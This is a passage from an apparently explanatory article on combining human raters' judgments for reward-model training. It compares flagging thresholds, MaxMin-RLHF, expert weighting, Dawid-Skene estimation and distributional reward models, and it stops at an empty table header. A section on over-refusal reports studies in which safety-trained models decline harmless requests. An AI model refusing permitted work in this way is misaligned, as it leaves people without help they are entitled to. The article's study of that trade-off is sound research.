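| Flags required | Flawed responses caught | Clean responses marked as flawed | Responses marked if one rater always objects and the others object only by mistake |
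| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 23% | 100% |
| 2 | 47% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The last column fits both a nurse who always recognizes a wrong dose and a rater who always objects to exclamation marks. Their votes look the same, so no choice of k can flag the wrong doses without also flagging the exclamation marks. The any-flag rule labels exclamation marks "flawed" every time, but it labels a subtle flaw that all five raters can notice 83% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to penalize exclamation marks more heavily than the subtle flaw.

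The second premise, that most raters miss the flaw, therefore covers two situations. If every rater sometimes notices the flaw, a developer can hire more raters and require more than one flag. But if only one kind of expert can notice it, requiring a second flag discards most of those experts' objections.

The any-flag rule also gets stricter as the panel grows. With 20 raters of the same kind, it marks 64% of clean responses as flawed. Requiring 4 flags out of 20 catches 89% of flaws and wrongly flags 1.6% of clean responses, which is better on both counts than requiring one flag out of five. Taking the minimum score likewise makes responses look worse when more people rate them. If each rater's score for a clean response varies randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 point, the minimum is on average 1.2 points too low with five raters and 1.9 points too low with 20.

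These calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that for panels of language models, the number of judges matters less than how strongly their errors are correlated. It adjusts for correlated votes with the beta-binomial model, a standard correction. With a correlation of 0.3, the any-flag rule in the example catches 64% of flaws with 14% false alarms, and majority voting catches 26% with 2.9%. The choice of k then makes less difference because the raters tend to notice and miss the same things.

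*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a k-of-n rule on 14 language models that judged feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so the second premise held. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

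If each judge had independently caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, a threshold of four objections would have caught 48% of it. The judges evidently missed many of the same flaws, and lowering the threshold can't catch a flaw that no judge notices. Jain and colleagues also needed human-labeled examples to choose the threshold of four. They chose it to estimate accurately how often a model's feedback was valid, not to minimize the harm from wrong labels.

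### When one flag is enough

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors and on how common flaws are. Let π be the share of responses that are flawed, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. A response with exactly k flags should count as flawed if:

π × P(k flags if flawed) × M > (1 − π) × P(k flags if clean) × F

In the five-rater example with independent errors, 36% of flawed responses and 20% of clean ones get exactly one flag, so a lone flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.77. Exactly two flags multiply them by 14, and exactly three by 117. If 10% of responses are flawed, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 9 before any rating, so acting on a lone flag is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 5.1 times as bad as a false alarm (9 ÷ 1.77).

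| Share of responses that are flawed | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, at which one flag is best | At which two flags are best | At which three flags are best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 56 to 456 | 6.9 to 56 | 0.8 to 6.9 |
| 10% | 5.1 to 41 | 0.6 to 5.1 | 0.08 to 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.6 to 4.6 | 0.07 to 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

Above the upper limit of the first range, even a response that no rater flagged is too risky to accept, because all five raters may have missed something.

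The any-flag rule suits checking for wrong drug doses, where a miss could do hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm. It suits writing much less, because a clumsy sentence does little damage and a model that avoids whatever any one reader dislikes will lose its jokes, unusual metaphors and firm opinions. If 10% of responses are flawed and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, requiring two flags is best.

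*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* tested this kind of tuning on groups of up to 15 radiologists. The researchers chose thresholds on half of the mammograms and checked them on the other half. They set a separate threshold for each of three goals: catching more cancers, raising fewer false alarms and maximizing overall accuracy. Tuning the threshold to the goal improved the results.

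### Over-refusal

When developers train a model to avoid harm, false alarms can lead to *over-refusal*, in which the model declines harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes over-refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with requests that sound risky but are harmless in context.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models clearly over-refuse after safety training. It compares several methods on 500 ordinary requests and a set of harmful ones. Models trained with R2D reliably refused harmful requests but often refused many more ordinary ones too. Models trained with SafeChain refused fewer ordinary requests, but the method gave limited protection. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though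 models trained with it still refused some ordinary requests.

Other results suggest that safety training can avoid many false refusals. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a safety-trained system refused 1.86% of 913 difficult but harmless prompts, compared with 1.33% for the base model, a difference of about five prompts. The researchers detected refusals by comparing the opening words of responses with standard refusal phrases, so they may have missed unusual ones. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on examples containing an explicit refusal statement wrongly refused more often than models trained only on the reasons for refusing, which had the lowest rate of false refusals and were about as safe. The length of the examples did not explain the difference.

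These studies show that false alarms have a real downside, which a developer should include in F. None of them changed the rule for combining raters' judgments, so they don't show how much over-refusal the any-flag rule would cause.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the minimum over groups of raters instead of individuals. It borrows social choice theory's egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

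Their first result concerns ordinary pooled training, in which one reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. They show that the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that fit a particular group is at least:

ε × (1 − η) ÷ 4D

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the reward model's features. The mismatch carries over to the language model, so a small or unusual group gets less than it would from a model trained for it alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't count against pooling in particular, because any single model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, must fall short of at least one group's ideal if two groups want different things.

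The method itself works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Each reward model then trains on the choices of its assigned raters. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments settle.
4. While training the language model, the developer repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise it.

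The developer therefore needs to know which rater made each choice and to have several choices from each rater. In the first experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote positive but long reviews after pooled training, and positive, short ones after MaxMin training.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating three pairs of rater groups with different preferences. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group preferred the trained model to the original, averaged over the three pairs.

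| Training | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin training helped the second group without hurting the first. But its reward models apparently learned from groups of equal size, so the first row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gained about 4 points instead of 12. Each test also used only 50 prompts.

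*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later confirmed that the size of the minority matters. It repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. Below that, the minority's reward model had too little data. The paper's alternative learns one set of features from everyone's choices and separate weights on those features for each group. In a version of the task where both groups valued brevity, the alternative raised a 1% minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for training on the true rewards. On mathematics problems, it did better with minorities of up to 10% but worse at 15% and 20%.

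*FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains that a related method from 2024, Group Robust Preference Optimization, gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. If a group of careless raters chooses at random, no model can predict its choices, so training may keep increasing the weight on noise. *TPO* (2026) objects that these methods treat each group as fixed, although its prompts and preferences may change. It proposes guarding against changes in the mix of groups, in prompts and in preferences together.

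These methods are still mainly research proposals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and similar approaches make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

### The worst-off group and the strictest rater

Protecting the worst-off group can lead to a very different model from obeying the strictest person. In an invented example, a strict group makes up 20% of raters and a tolerant group 80%. Both groups score the overall quality of three answers to a delicate medical question from 0 to 10, and can flag an answer as harmful.

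| Answer | Strict group's score | Tolerant group's score | Average over all raters | Lower of the two scores | Does anyone flag harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 7 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 | no |
| Careful answer | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 6 | yes |
| Blunt answer | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 2 | yes |

Averaging selects the blunt answer, the any-flag rule selects the refusal, and MaxMin selects the careful answer. The any-flag rule counts objections to harm but not the tolerant group's frustration at being refused. Under MaxMin, the tolerant group can be the worst off, and protecting it then makes the model less strict.

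Grouping raters also reduces the effect of noise. If 20 raters' scores vary randomly by 1 point, the lowest score is on average 1.9 points too low. If the developer averages the scores within two groups of ten, the lower average is about 0.2 points too low. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's quirk, but also of one nurse's warning. The nurse would be placed in whichever of the two groups shared most of their other preferences, and that group's average would hide the objection to the wrong dose. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for groups whose members nearly agree on what is best.

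MaxMin has a further difficulty when the rewards come from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged. But it can change which group has the lowest average reward, and so which group the training favors. The developer therefore needs a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the starting model, and the raters' choices alone do not justify one. The developer also needs a common unit, because a group with stronger or more consistent preferences will have larger gaps.

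### Equal raters and decisive objections

A theorem from November 2026 clarifies what a developer accepts by making one objection enough. Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, consider people who each assign every object to one category, while the combined result may put an object in several. They impose three conditions:

- Independence: an object's categories depend only on how people classified that object.
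- Supportiveness: an object gets a category only if somebody proposed it.
- Responsibility: whenever an object gets a category, at least one supporter's classifications would have secured it whatever the others reported.

Only *junta rules* meet all three conditions. For each object and category, there is a fixed set of people, the junta, and the object gets the category exactly when at least one member proposes it. Majority voting and rules that require two supporters fail the responsibility condition, because no supporter's report is enough alone.

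Fioravanti and colleagues then require equal treatment, which means swapping two people's reports never changes the result. Everyone must therefore belong to every junta, so the rule has to accept every category that anyone proposes.

The theorem fits labels for different kinds of flaw better than a choice between "flawed" and "fine". One rater may call a response manipulative and another inaccurate, and both can be right. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) similarly kept every rater's label for the emotion in a recording, because a voice can be both sad and angry. On four databases, systems trained this way outperformed those trained on majority labels. If the only labels are "flawed" and "fine", however, the theorem would give a lone "fine" the same power as a lone "flawed", so a disputed response would get both labels.

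The any-flag rule avoids that contradiction by making only objections decisive. But if one rater's flag is enough and all raters have equal power, then every rater's flag is enough, including that of the rater who dislikes exclamation marks. The developer has to treat raters unequally to let the nurse's objection decide without giving every other rater the same veto.

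## Giving experts more weight

A developer who wants the nurse's objection to outweigh a complaint about exclamation marks can give the two raters different weights. The developer can base the weights on raters' credentials, their measured accuracy on responses with known answers, or how often they agree with other people. These criteria can rank the same raters in opposite orders.

### Credentials

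Credentials are the easiest of these to check, but they do not predict accuracy reliably. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts were consistent about who would do best, but their rankings predicted performance poorly. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar test of 76 people in natural resource management. Academic title, type of employer and age made no clear difference to accuracy. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published a report or paper judged their own uncertainty better than the 22 who had not.

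A qualification in the task itself can be more informative than years of experience. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, more often than any other group, while years of work experience had no significant effect. A nursing qualification is therefore a reason to give a rater's judgments extra weight on drug doses, but not on prose style.

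### Weights from measured accuracy

If a developer has tested the raters on responses with known answers, there is a formula for the best weights. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. It applies when a question has two answers that are equally likely in advance, the raters make mistakes independently, and each rater's probability p of being right is known:

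weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights of the raters on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. A lay rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so five of them have a combined weight of 2.03. The expert therefore outvotes them even when all five take the other side, though the expert is right only 54% of the time in that case. Across all questions, the weighted vote of these six people is right 90% of the time, compared with 77% for an unweighted majority with ties broken at random. That 90% is the same as the expert's own accuracy, because the lay raters never change the result.

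A developer can use the same weights on pooled comparisons by multiplying the loss on each comparison by the rater's weight. The expert's comparisons then count 5.4 times as much as a lay rater's. One such expert alongside four lay raters would always decide which response scores higher, because any weight more than 4 times a lay rater's exceeds the combined weight of all four.

Errors in measuring a rater's accuracy, p, distort the weights of the best raters most. Someone who gets 19 of 20 test questions right has a weight of 2.94, and someone who gets all 20 right has an infinite weight, although the two may be equally good. A developer therefore needs long tests or a cap on the weights.

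Studies of other visual judgments support testing people's skill, though the gains vary. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that choosing people by their screening test scores made teams modestly more accurate, and that averaging the members' answers improved accuracy further. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites earlier research on visual perception and on diagnosing breast and skin cancer, in which groups whose members differed substantially in skill did worse than their best member.

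### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Weights based on overall accuracy can mislead when most responses are correct. Suppose 10% of responses contain a wrong drug dose. A nurse flags 90% of the wrong doses, and each of four lay raters flags 10% of them. Each of the five also flags 5% of the correct responses. The nurse is right 94.5% of the time and each lay rater 86.5%, which gives weights of 2.84 and 1.86. When only the nurse flags a response, the four lay raters outvote the nurse 7.43 to 2.84.

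That result is wrong, because the lay raters' silence is almost worthless as evidence. They stay silent on 90% of wrong doses and 95% of correct ones. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, avoid the problem by measuring the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA separately. In their model, changing a rater's answer from "fine" to "flawed" raises the log-odds of a flaw by:

ln(H ÷ (1 − H)) + ln((1 − FA) ÷ FA)

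This is 5.14 for the nurse and 0.75 for each lay rater. Before any rating, the odds of a wrong dose are 1 to 9. When only the nurse flags the response, her objection multiplies those odds by 18, and each lay rater's silence multiplies them by 0.95. The result is 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%, so the nurse now prevails even though no rating has changed. To get these figures, a developer has to test raters on many responses with subtle flaws, since a test made up mostly of clean responses would hardly distinguish the nurse from the others.

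### Dawid-Skene

Usually nobody has an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without one. They were working on patient records, in which the true facts are often unavailable. The method is still a standard way to combine crowdworkers' labels. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, explain the procedure, which for flawed and clean responses works as follows:

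1. The algorithm takes the majority vote on each response as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, it calculates each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the share of responses that are flawed.
3. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is flawed. For "flawed", it multiplies the share of flawed responses by the probability that each rater would have answered as they did if the response were flawed. It does the same for "clean" and compares the two products.
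4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method works well when raters' mistakes are scattered. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators, in which Dawid-Skene recovered the true label 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often than majority voting. In a version where the annotators' error rates depended on the true category, the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

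Dawid-Skene can even find a few experts in a large crowd if everyone else is guessing. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyzes a crowd in which experts are always right and the others toss a coin. As the crowd grows, majority voting becomes reliable only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the crowd's size. With fewer experts, majority voting ends up no better than guessing, but Dawid-Skene can still do well because experts agree with one another more often than guessers agree with anyone.

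Lay raters who overlook a subtle flaw all answer "fine", so their errors are not random. In an invented example, a nurse and four lay raters judge 1,000 responses. All five flag the 100 responses with an obvious flaw, only the nurse flags the 100 with a wrong dose, and nobody flags the other 800. The majority vote labels the wrong doses as clean, so the algorithm counts the nurse's flags on them as false alarms.

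| | True hit rate | Estimated hit rate | True false-alarm rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
| Each lay rater | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The only perfect rater gets the worst score, while the four lay raters, who miss half the flaws, appear perfect. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because the lay raters' failure to flag the wrong doses now counts as proof that those doses are right.

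The majority vote in step 1 is only part of the cause. Dawid-Skene also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If each lay rater independently noticed half of the flaws, all four would give the same answer on only one flaw in eight, but here they give the same answer on every one. Under this assumption, one rater who often raises false alarms is a much more likely explanation than four who keep missing the same flaws, so the correct labels would fit the ratings worse than the wrong ones do.

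Raykar and colleagues introduce their method with this problem, a single true expert among novices who all make the same mistake. But their algorithm also starts from the votes and assumes that raters' errors are independent, which they acknowledge is not true in general. A developer can add prior knowledge about raters, which works like adding imaginary test results to each person's record. In the example, bringing the nurse's false-alarm rate down to 1% would take thousands of these results, and the developer would also have to specify that the other four raters miss many flaws. A developer who already knew that much would have little need to estimate it from consensus.

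### Finding experts by their agreement

Weights based on agreement go wrong when the judge is mediocre, even without a shared blind spot. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's accuracy from how often they expect to agree with that expert. A judge who is right 60% of the time will agree with an expert who is right 90% of the time on 58% of questions, because they are both right on 54% and both wrong on 4%. The same judge will agree with a 60% lay rater on 52%. With those figures in the formula for weights, the expert gets 0.32 and five such lay raters get 0.40 together, so they outvote the expert, who would have won if the weights had reflected true accuracy.

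Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, observe that most methods "implicitly strengthen the majority answers" and propose finding experts by looking for a small group whose members agree unusually often. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the person who agrees least with those remaining, then keeps whichever group agreed most closely. On a medical quiz that 45 people took, the majority answer was right on 66.7% of questions. Voting within the selected group raised this to 97.2%, above the best individual's 92%. On an English quiz, however, voting within the selected group lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 40.0%. A variant that relied on the most reliable people (at least two) reached 73.3%.

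This approach needs at least two experts who can agree with each other, and other raters who disagree among themselves. The quizzes were hard and had four to six possible answers per question, so people who didn't know the answer guessed different ones. In the example with the nurse, the four lay raters agree with one another on every response, so the algorithm would remove the nurse first, and would do the same if there were two nurses.

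Language models can also agree closely without being accurate. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had models judge whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarized. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the language models tested matched the human labels only 70 to 74% of the time. The labels may explain some of that gap, because human raters agreed with one another on just 73% of judgments. Still, a method that inferred accuracy from agreement would rate the two models well above the human raters whose judgment they were supposed to reproduce.

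### Expert and lay readers

Giving experts more weight could make a model worse for everybody else if experts and lay people want opposite things. Two overlapping studies of creative writing tested how much their preferences differ. In both, 28 writers competed with language models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Nearly all the writers had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without being told which was which.

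GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of the AI passages from the same instructions as the human writers, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and these fine-tuned versions wrote the other AI passages.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 judgments from the 28 MFA-trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used 131 lay judges and decided each pair by majority vote of three experts or five lay people. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage for writing quality.

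| Study and condition | Experts | Lay readers | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon, instructions only | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, instructions only | about 27% | about 57% | about 31 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 12 |

The approximate figures come from the published odds ratios. Each ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds, which squares the ordinary odds, so reading it as ordinary odds exaggerates the preference. The experts' ratio of 0.13 corresponds to a preference for human writing of less than three to one, rather than the roughly eight to one it suggests at first.

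The two studies differ on whether the gap closed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but with only 90 pairs, their result is also compatible with a true gap of 20 points. Chakrabarty and colleagues had far more lay judgments and found that a significant difference remained. Their gap of 12 points is probably the better estimate of how individual readers differ, also because majority voting tends to exaggerate a group's leaning. If each expert independently prefers the human passage 73.5% of the time, a majority of three will prefer it 83% of the time, close to the 82.7% that Chakrabarty and Dhillon report. The two papers evidently use the same expert judgments, since the writers, the number of passages and the experts' rates of agreement match, so they don't independently confirm that the experts changed their minds.

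In explaining their judgments, lay readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and commented on the narrator's voice, imagery, sentence structure and overwriting. Lay readers sometimes objected to what the task required. One complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

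Clichés partly explain why the experts disliked the passages AI wrote from instructions alone. An AI-detection program recognized 97% of those passages, and the more machine-like the program rated a passage, the less the experts liked it. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute 16.4% of that relationship to the density of clichés. The program recognized only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models, and clichés no longer had a significant effect.

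### What fine-tuning on books can show

These results suggest that, at least in some cases, a developer can fix what experts notice without losing lay readers' approval. In the larger study, fine-tuning raised experts' preference for AI writing by about 31 points and lay readers' preference by about 13. Lay readers had tolerated the clichés but apparently did not need them. In the earlier medical example, by contrast, the strict group preferred refusals, and pleasing one group meant disappointing the other.

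The studies did not test expert weighting, though. The models learned from published books, not expert ratings, and the studies used no reward model. A book gives a model thousands of good sentences to learn from, while a rating only records which of two passages someone preferred. A model trained on expert ratings might remove the clichés or learn some other habit that the reward model happened to score highly. The fine-tuned passages also covered only 30 of the 50 authors and came from one model instead of three, so training was not the only difference in the comparison.

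*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) is closer to a direct test. It describes reward models trained on professional writers' edits, on the assumption that the edited version is better. When experts compared new passages, they agreed with the best reward model 66% of the time, or 72.2% when the two passages' scores differed by more than one point. Leading language models and existing reward models had performed close to chance at judging writing quality, so the edits evidently contained information those models lacked. Still, 66% agreement is modest for a score used in training, which would magnify its errors.

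Edits can be more informative than scores because they show where a flaw is and how to fix it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), expert writers ranked the version of a paragraph edited by a writer first 65% of the time. They also significantly preferred AI text edited by a language model to the unedited version. The model's edits hardly improved when experts marked the bad passages, which suggests that rewriting was harder for the model than finding the problem. Experts were the judges in both studies, so the results don't show whether lay readers would have liked the changes.

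### Copy-editors and "slop"

Experts can see the same flaws and still disagree about the verdict. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors whether news articles and answers to questions were "slop", a common term for low-quality AI text. The editors then highlighted the problems and labeled each by type. All three judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

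The editors hardly agreed on whether an article was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look too low when one answer is uncommon. But the editors called 36% of articles slop, and an alternative measure designed for that situation still gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

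Their highlights overlapped much more. Depending on the pair, 64 to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages another highlighted. This resembles the hate speech study, in which raters highlighted the same words but chose different labels, and it is what different tolerance thresholds would produce. However, the overlap figure does not correct for chance, so editors who highlighted large parts of an article would overlap even if they had different problems in mind.

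The editors' labels for types of problem show that they shared a standard for some kinds of flaw but not for others, which the single question "Is this slop?" hid. On the alternative measure, agreement was 0.75 for factual errors, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for lack of substance and 0.51 for incoherence, but only 0.24 for tone and for relevance, and 0.15 for repetitive or formulaic structure.

The MFA-trained writers agreed much more on quality, with a kappa of 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after. One likely reason is that they compared two passages. A strict and a tolerant editor can disagree about whether either passage is slop while agreeing on which is worse. The tasks and texts also differed, so the higher agreement can't be attributed to the comparison format alone.

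### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement among experts that different thresholds don't fully explain. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session practicing with the scales together, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

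Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explained the limits of AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three raters' scores would raise these figures to only 0.223 and 0.556.

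The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes could be most dangerous. On average, their scores deviated by 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 on responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In Jafari and colleagues' figures, the deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, although they describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. These differences between topics are small on a five-point scale. Raters differed more from one another, and on boundaries the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 3.82 and the strictest 2.13.

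In interviews afterward, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach:

- Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally accepted responses that avoided active harm.
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure.
- Expert C emphasized cultural context and how little an AI can know about the user, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI.

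Expert C's rule explains the most extreme result. Expert C gave 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. Expert A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Their average score of about 3 matches neither standard. A reward model trained on it would rate nearly every response as mediocre at setting boundaries, which none of the three experts' approaches implies.

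Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that further discussion would not resolve it. The evidence is strong on boundaries and weaker elsewhere. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't separate stable differences in approach from random variation in how the same person rates on different occasions. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can find a coherent reason for scores that were partly arbitrary. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales, first saying that 5 is the best score on every factor and later treating Expert C's very high harm scores as a sign that Expert C saw more danger. If 5 was the best score, Expert C was strict about boundaries and lenient about harm, which is harder to explain as a single strict approach.

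A written guideline could partly resolve even the dispute about boundaries by stating whether a response must explicitly say that it comes from an AI. The three psychiatrists could probably apply the guideline consistently, but agreement among their labels would not show that the rule was right.

None of the three grounds for weighting would settle the matter either. The psychiatrists have comparable credentials. Nobody can calculate how accurate they are, because there is no record of which responses helped. Weights based on agreement would favor whichever two happened to give similar ratings.

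### When experts share a standard

Experts are more likely to converge if they find out when they were wrong. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy that a flagged shadow was harmless, and a pharmacist can look up a maximum dose. Expert B pointed out that psychiatrists have no comparable test for a good response. They were rating single replies to fictional people, and even in clinical practice a reply's effects may take months to appear.

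Experts also tend to agree less when a question requires them to weigh more considerations. The copy-editors agreed fairly well on whether a passage contained a factual error, but not on whether its faults added up to slop. To judge a whole response, an expert must trade one quality against another, such as warmth against caution, and professional training doesn't settle every such trade-off. Being able to spot a flaw doesn't by itself show that experts should have special authority over these choices.

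The MFA-trained writers may agree partly because they notice things that other readers miss, and partly because their teachers gave them the same tastes. They were 25 to 35 years old, lived in the United States and mostly came from a few leading programs. Lay readers also preferred the improved passages, which is some evidence that the writers do notice more, since a taste peculiar to their group would be less likely to please outsiders.

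A developer can find out which situation applies before choosing weights by having several experts rate the same sample and measuring their agreement on each question separately. Jafari and colleagues recommend this, and they recommend ordinary averaging only for questions where agreement is adequate. For the other questions, they suggest that experts state their approach before they start, so that the developer can keep the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't choose this way, because the next user may be in crisis or may only be curious about ways to cope with stress.

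## Reward models that predict the spread of judgments

The psychiatrists' average score for boundaries was about 3, which matched none of their individual standards. Every rule described so far would replace their three scores with one. A *distributional reward model* instead predicts the whole spread of scores that raters would give a response. The developer can then choose an aggregation rule after training, and change it later without collecting new ratings.

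### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such a model in 2023, in the paper that proved the Borda count result. Their method, distributional preference learning, needs only ordinary anonymous comparisons and comes in two versions.

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. Together these describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters would give. The predicted chance that response a beats response b is the chance that a random score from a's curve is higher than a random score from b's:

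P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) ÷ √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ turns a position on the bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The loss for a comparison that a won is −log P(a beats b), as in Bradley-Terry training. Suppose a's mean is 1 point higher. If both responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If raters differ more about b, so that its standard deviation is 2, a wins only 69% of the time.

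In the categorical version, the reward model gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores instead of assuming a bell curve. The predicted chance that response a wins is the total probability of every combination in which it scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can represent raters who are split into two camps. For example, a response that scores high with probability 0.8 and very low with probability 0.2 beats a mediocre response 80% of the time.

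One comparison shows only which response won, so the reward model has to infer the spread from many comparisons. A response with a wide spread loses to weaker responses, and beats stronger ones, more often than its mean alone would suggest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much hidden differences matter across a dataset:

r² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

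If the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.75, so the text of the responses accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. The rest comes from things the reward model has no information about, such as who the rater was.

### Two labeling tasks in one dataset

The main experiment used the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by its 0.01 quantile, the level below which only 1% of the predicted scores fall. They checked how often the harmful answer to a trick prompt scored higher than the safe one.

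| Reward model | Score used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
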